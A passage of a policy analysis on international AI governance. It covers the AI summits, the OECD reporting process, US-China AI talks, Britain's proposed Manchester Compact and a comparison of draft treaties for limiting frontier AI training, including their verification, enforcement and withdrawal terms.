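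The Seoul summit of May 2024 went further. Ministers promised to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Only a few leading developers had such a framework at the time, but about a dozen companies had one by February 2025. This is reasonably good evidence that a promise to publish can work without a penalty for breaking it. But the frameworks differed widely, and each company judged for itself whether it was following its own.

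France, which hosted the next summit, widened the subject to jobs, energy and access to AI, and governments did not agree on the risk thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity and did not adequately address national security. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concluded that "the appetite for significant regulation appears to have waned."

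More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration emphasized spreading the benefits of AI, and everything in it was voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

A separate series of meetings on military AI shows that support can fall as a text becomes more specific. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action in The Hague in 2023. China declined the longer blueprint agreed in Seoul the next year. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a list of twenty non-binding principles, and the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister compared the governments' position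 to a prisoner's dilemma, since none wanted to restrict itself more than its adversaries did. The fall from about 60 endorsements to 35 cannot be attributed to the wording alone, because tension between Washington and its European allies may also have contributed.

### Company reports and a scientific panel

The Hiroshima Process has the only regular reporting system for advanced AI developers. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed a code of conduct for these developers in October 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, opened a questionnaire on how companies assess risks, protect their systems and disclose what their models can do. About twenty organizations answered in the first round, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as firms that build no large models. No leading Chinese developer took part.

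The OECD publishes companies' answers without checking them. A company can describe its testing in general terms and omit a model that failed. But because companies answer the same questions, gaps are easier to see, and a customer or regulator can ask why one company published much less than another. The process has become somewhat more demanding since it began, moving from principles to a code and then to public reports. The added demands fall on companies that volunteered, and governments took on no new obligations.

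The United Nations offers wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and an annual dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military uses. The panel assesses evidence but is not allowed to tell governments what to do. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The panel can be useful to the many governments that lack their own experts, but it has no right to demand information from a developer.

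UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under a convention whose members decide by consensus, and after ten years they had produced no binding limit. UNESCO's recommendation and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization add forums, but neither gives other states a way to check what a government reports about its most advanced models.

### The United States and China talk directly

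American and Chinese officials held their only formal meeting on AI under President Biden in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed under Trump as part of a wider negotiation. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026.

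Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, except that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and China's State Council used "AI". The two also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

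*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House did not define an incident. American officials had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security. A definition that narrow would leave out a near miss inside a company, which might be the most useful thing to report. A broad definition would require each government to know much more about its own developers and to share that information with its main rival.

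A channel also works only if somebody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Still, both governments have a strong interest in knowing when a sudden cyberattack came from a runaway AI system and not from the other's armed forces. Maintaining the channel is closer to a coordination problem than limiting training would be, so the channel may be useful without penalties.

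In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month and promised to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced the promise on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The promise is much broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it would work. At the same time, Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies, as Udinmwen noted.

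### Did light terms bring in the two main powers?

Light terms made it possible for the United States and China to support the same text, as they did at Bletchley and New Delhi, but did not ensure that both would. The United States refused the Paris statement, the UN panel and the A Coruña principles, although none of them carried penalties. China stayed out of the Seoul ministerial statement and the Hiroshima Process, which were equally light.

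A change of president explains part of the American record, since Biden's administration supported Bletchley and Seoul and Trump's rejected Paris. But Trump's administration also endorsed New Delhi, which was mainly about spreading AI, not controlling it. The sponsor seems to matter too. China was more willing to join UN bodies than a G7-led process, and the United States was more willing to deal with China directly than through the UN. There are only about ten cases, and governments rarely give their full reasons for signing, but the cases suggest that removing penalties from a text will not attract a government that objects to its subject or sponsor.

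Wide membership has not made the agreements much stricter so far. The summits became more demanding between Bletchley and Seoul, then less demanding. Military AI principles became more detailed but lost supporters. The Council of Europe narrowed the scope of its convention before anyone had signed it. The clearest progress has come from company reporting and the US-China talks, which have few participants. Three years is a short test. The ozone negotiators moved from research to binding limits in slightly less time, but a major power was pushing for those limits. No government with a leading AI industry has yet pushed for binding limits on AI.

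### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to change this when it leads the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham first offered Britain as an honest broker in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he set out four guardrails for a Manchester Compact, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists:

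- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

The second and third would be more demanding than anything in the summit declarations, because experts could compare a developer's report with their own findings. But Burnham left out important details. He gave no deadline for reporting an incident and did not explain who would appoint the experts or what would happen if a developer refused them. His government's cyber security bill is far more specific. It requires operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and increases the fines for those that do not comply.

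Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. This order is risky because Britain would be asking other countries to accept independent checks that it does not yet require by law, and a long negotiation would give it a reason to postpone requiring them.

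In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. On present evidence, the United States will be harder to persuade than China. It has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Stan quotes Kratsios warning in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Because the G20 works by consensus, American opposition could reduce the Compact to another set of general aims.

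Turobov (2025) is more hopeful about the G20. He and his colleagues analysed 71 of its official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in its discussions of AI governance. He saw this as quiet cooperation. It could equally mean that officials agreed on texts by avoiding the subjects on which their governments compete, and a limit on systems that improve themselves would be hard to discuss without raising those subjects. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, expected a declaration at the 2025 Johannesburg summit to show that the group could make meaningful progress on AI, but the United States boycotted the summit.

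Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Those standards could be useful even if the G20 rejects them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), also from Chatham House, argues that a crisis could lead to significant international rules if governments have prepared treaty frameworks and agreed in advance which risks are unacceptable. The Chernobyl convention supports this. Negotiators finished it within five months partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents the year before, though few governments had used them. An existing standard for AI incidents would give negotiators a similar start, although they might have less than five months after a serious accident.

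## Which states a binding AI agreement would need

No AI agreement between governments so far limits what a developer may train. A binding agreement would, so its negotiators would have to decide which states it needed. A handful of governments could enforce a cap on the largest training runs, but almost every government would have to help stop criminals from misusing models that anyone can download.

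### Where the chips, developers and models are

Two countries have most of the world's AI capacity, and they depend on chipmakers in a few others.

| Part of the industry | Main companies or share | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Mostly Nvidia | United States |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, about 90 percent | Taiwan |
| Most advanced machines for printing circuits | ASML, all of them | Netherlands |
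| High-speed memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Large AI clusters, March 2025 | 75 percent and 15 percent of computing power | United States, China |
| People credited on major models | 2,164 and 544 | United States, China |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that this supply chain is too narrow and complex for an outsider to copy. If the United States, China and their close allies acted together, no other country could produce the most advanced AI chips. China is trying to replicate each step itself, but MIRI considers its progress slow.

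The figures for large clusters come from a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, whose sample covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. New data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere have probably changed the shares since. The last row adds up the contributors whom six companies named on a major model, as counted in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It leaves out two other American companies, Anthropic and xAI, because they do not publish enough detail.

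American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a 2026 estimate that Finke uses. It compares released models, so it would miss any stronger model that a company kept for its own use.

### Few members for a training cap, many for misuse

If only the United States stopped advancing its AI, MIRI's drafters estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country would need perhaps a couple of years. To make the halt last longer, the two would have to keep advanced chips from everyone else. They would need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to cooperate, and probably Japan, a major supplier of chipmaking equipment. A country outside the agreement could keep using the chips it already owned, but they would wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

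Including Taiwan would be difficult because China claims it as its territory and would not accept it as a party to a treaty. The drafters point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Half a dozen governments could do much less about models that developers have already published. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five times the limit in MIRI's draft, but it runs on a single advanced chip, and the draft leaves groups of up to 16 such chips unmonitored. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. Many of them have public files, and MIRI accepts that nobody can stop people from using those models. It would ban only large-scale further training of them.

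Someone in any country could use such a model to plan a cyberattack or get help with a biological weapon. Preventing this depends on police, network operators and suppliers of genetic material nearly everywhere, and many governments would need money and training to do it more than they would need the threat of a penalty. Few states have developers able to build stronger models, so far fewer would have to agree to stop their release, though a single company could undo everyone else's restraint by publishing one.

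### How cheaper training adds to the list

The computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's amount, according to an estimate in MIRI's draft. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100 chips today. The table shows how many chips a training run of the same length would take in later years, and what they would cost at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each.

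| Years from now | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $3.1 billion |
| 2 | 11,000 | $350 million |
| 4 | 1,200 | $39 million |
| 6 | 140 | $4 million |
| 8 | 15 | $500,000 |

Within two years, almost any government able to obtain the chips could afford them. After eight years, the run would fit on a group of chips too small to fall under the monitoring rules in MIRI's draft. These figures exclude the cost of buildings and electricity, but also any improvements in the chips. Some governments may not wait for the price to fall. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) describes states investing heavily in national computing infrastructure.

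Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to around two years of normal progress.

Members can lower the cap to keep up. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body lower it immediately for 30 days, but a longer change would need approval from both the United States and China. Each reduction would also catch developers in more countries, whose governments would have a reason to object because they would have something to give up. An agreement that began with six states would therefore have only a few years to recruit many more, unless it also slowed research into better algorithms. MIRI's draft would ban such research and forbid members' citizens from helping with it abroad. Some researchers might still move to a country outside the agreement, and MIRI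 acknowledges that even a few could make a large difference there.

### Three draft agreements

Researchers and campaign groups have proposed several agreements that would bind the leading developers. MIRI's draft, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would stop the most advanced training immediately. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues recommended in 2025, would let development continue until public safety institutes judged a model too dangerous. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge et al., 2024), published by the campaign group ControlAI, would have countries pass strict domestic laws before building international institutions.

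| | MIRI's draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed above 10²²; ban on some research | Audits above a threshold that safety institutes set; a pause if they find the risk unacceptable | National bans and licences meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years |
| Verification | Declared chip sites, inspectors, national intelligence | Chip sales records, remote monitoring, inspections | National regulators at first |
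| Penalties | Sanctions, loss of chips, sabotage, military force | None named | Closure of projects, loss of licences, prosecution |
| Entry | The US and China lead; others join them | Must include the US and China | Countries act at once; international institutions follow |
| Outsiders | No advanced chips; sabotage or force if they go ahead | No terms | Left to the second phase |

MIRI's draft is the most detailed. Members would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100s into a declared site. A training run between the two thresholds would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre.

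### Why the United States and China would join

MIRI expects the two governments to join out of fear. Its *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods, and MIRI argues that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should persuade leaders.

A simple example shows the effect of such a belief. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 points, losing it at minus 100 and a tie at zero. It thinks a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth minus 1,000, whether one country races or both do. The table gives its expected payoffs.

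| | Rival keeps the agreement | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps the agreement | 0 | −190 |
| Government races | −10 | −100 |

This government has no reason to cheat if its rival complies, because cheating would leave it 10 points worse off on average even if it were certain to win the race. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, cheating would gain it 45 points and the two countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. The gain disappears at about 9 percent. Yet even at 10 percent, the government would race if it expected its rival to, since losing the race would be worse than joining it. For both to hold back, each government would therefore have to fear catastrophe and believe that the other did too.

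The drafters admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. Abecassis, one of the drafters, compares the agreement to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Those allies could usually see the threat, but officials still disagree about whether superhuman AI would be one.

Each government could also think the deal favoured the other. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, as the drafters acknowledge. But existing models would stay in use, so China would have to accept a halt while the United States had the better models.

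The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require less at first. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (Barten, 2024) says that all AI at the time was far below the danger level, so signing would not have restricted it. Developers could go on building general models if they showed that the risk of losing control was below a limit such as 0.002 percent a year. This makes the treaty easier to sign, but it would be harder to keep because the pause would begin when the leading models had become most valuable. A government that had never expected to face a pause might refuse to carry it out.

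Nobody can yet measure such a small risk either. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote a British government institute's warning that tests cannot certify a system as safe. An institute under pressure from its own government could treat this uncertainty as permission to continue.

*A Narrow Path* gives governments less assurance that others will stop too. A country that adopted the paper's laws first would restrain its own companies for 20 years without any promise from its rivals. By the MIRI drafters' estimate, the United States would lose its lead within about six months.

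### Who would punish either of them

In MIRI's draft, a council led by the United States and China would decide by consensus. Either country could therefore block a surprise inspection, including one of its own sites, or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter on inspections, since an accused state cannot refuse one.

That would leave the other government to act alone. The draft allows any member with credible evidence to take what it calls protective actions, normally after trying sanctions. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and attacking data centres. Members promise not to retaliate. Two nuclear powers would find both the threat of such actions and the promise not to retaliate hard to believe. The legal basis is also weak, because the draft relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which applies "if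 an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack.

The drafters mention a less violent option that they left out of the text. Each country could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently shut down the chips. This would not need a vote, and it would be a more credible threat than an air strike. But each government would be giving its main rival the power to disable part of its economy in any crisis, even if it had followed the rules.

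The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would leave each government to punish its own developers. If a Chinese institute found a Chinese model too dangerous, the Chinese government would have to stop the project, and the US government would have the same duty at home. Institutes may be able to run their most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, in which case each government would depend on its rival's judgment of its own models. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties were more effective when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms, but they recommend no penalty for a state that ignores a pause.

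*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians and can close projects, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. China's regulators answer to a government led by the Communist Party, which may want the project the regulators are supposed to stop. Local officials are another weak point because growth and investment help their careers. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, some local governments protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and interfering with monitors. This changed after Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed local governments. Officials in a city with a leading AI developer would have similar reasons to delay an inspection. The developer might also train several smaller models, each below the licensing threshold, and then combine them.

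China's civil nuclear industry suggests a more realistic design. Its regulators are not independent either, but they have technical expertise and work with IAEA inspectors. An AI treaty could likewise require competent national agencies and outside checks. It could also offer local officials equipment and training, which would bring inspectors into their facilities. None of this would help if Beijing itself decided to break the agreement. The same problem would arise in the United States if a president could dismiss a regulator who tried to stop a government project.

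### If a capable state stays out

MIRI's proposal would attract members by giving poorer countries technical help and all members access to supervised computing. Members would deny outsiders advanced chips and the machines to make them, and could ban imports of outsiders' AI services. People who moved abroad to continue prohibited research would risk arrest. If an outsider still went ahead with prohibited research, any member could use sabotage or force against it, and the other members would have to help or at least not interfere.

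These measures might stop a small country that depended on imported chips. The threat of force is much less believable against France, India or Russia, which all have nuclear weapons. Members might instead offer a large outsider an exemption, as nuclear suppliers did for India.

Even if a country outside the agreement had no dangerous AI project, members would have to pay to monitor it, and its companies could undercut members' companies by spending less on safety. MIRI expects the burden of monitoring to deter small countries from joining early, so the United States and China would have to carry most of it at first.

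The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no terms for outsiders. Barten argued that once the most powerful countries had signed, they would have an interest in preventing anyone from building uncontrollable AI elsewhere. He was probably right, but each would prefer the others to bear the burden of preventing it. *A Narrow Path* leaves the problem of outsiders to its international phase, when the first countries would already have stopped.

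If the United States or China stayed out, none of the three plans could work as intended. The remaining countries could try to slow that country down by restricting its supply of chips, but it would not be bound by the agreement's limits and would have a strong reason to build its own chip factories.

### Ending the agreement and leaving it early

Governments may hesitate to accept a limit without knowing when it will end. Finke surveyed treaties on arms and the environment and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most included terms for a state that wanted to leave before the treaty's goal had been met.

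He recommended a five-year agreement to limit AI training. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. This avoids asking governments to define "safe enough" before they know how. But developers that expected the agreement to expire could spend the five years preparing for a larger training run, and companies would know when to lobby against renewal.

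Finke also considered simpler tests, such as letting members raise the limit after a period without serious AI incidents. This would be fairly easy to check. However, a good record with existing models would be little evidence that more powerful ones are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

He based his recommendation of four months' notice for early withdrawal on one scenario, in which an outsider that was previously far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, although the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site would take 12. If members gave notice when construction began, they would be free to train by the time it finished. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

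MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. In Finke's scenario, members would then remain bound for eight months after the outsider's data centre opened, which is longer than the present American lead over China. The drafters would expect members to stop the outsider instead of racing it. A departing state would also have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment, and members could still use force against it afterwards. These terms would discourage governments from leaving, but also from joining, and a major power determined to leave could keep its chips anyway.

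Finke's calculation applies to a country outside the agreement that still has to build its data centres. The United States and China already have large ones, and with 100,000 H100s either could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations three days after leaving. The other would have some protection, since it could give notice the day after the first did and be released one day after it. The main damage would be the loss of the agreement. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, so wider membership could make a stricter exit rule possible.

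### Starting with the states that matter most

Negotiators could combine strict limits with wide membership in a tiered agreement. The United States, China and the main chipmaking states would accept the training cap, inspections and penalties. Other members would have lighter duties and receive technical help and access to supervised computing. As training became cheaper, a country would enter the stricter tier once its stock of chips passed a set total.

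The outer members would have to follow rules they did not make. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could amend the whole agreement by themselves, while everyone else could only make recommendations. France or India might reasonably refuse to join on such terms. A country close to the stricter tier might also leave the agreement, or hide some of its chips, to avoid entering that tier.

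Another design would delay every duty until the essential states had joined. The treaty could name them, or it could require a share of the world's AI computing power, much as the Kyoto Protocol required a share of emissions. On the 2025 estimates, the United States has 75 percent, China 15 percent and all other countries 10 percent. A threshold of 80 percent would let the treaty take effect without China. A threshold above 85 percent but no higher than 90 percent would require both the United States and China, and no other country. That range would disappear if the other countries together gained more computing power than China, so naming the two would be safer.

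Either version could reassure the United States and China, but a state whose membership is essential can hold out for concessions, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol. While it holds out, no state would have to limit anything.

MIRI also sketches a six-stage path. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, such as a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids or hospitals. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and the full agreement would take effect in the fourth stage. The last two stages would be for solving the safety problems and then developing superintelligence under international supervision.

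This order resembles the history of arms control, and the incident channel that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026 would fit the second stage. But governments could stop at any stage, and the early stages would do nothing to slow AI development. If the number of chips needed to train a given model kept falling by two-thirds each year, it would drop from 100,000 to about 1,200 during four years of confidence-building. By then, many countries outside the agreement might have enough chips to train the model.
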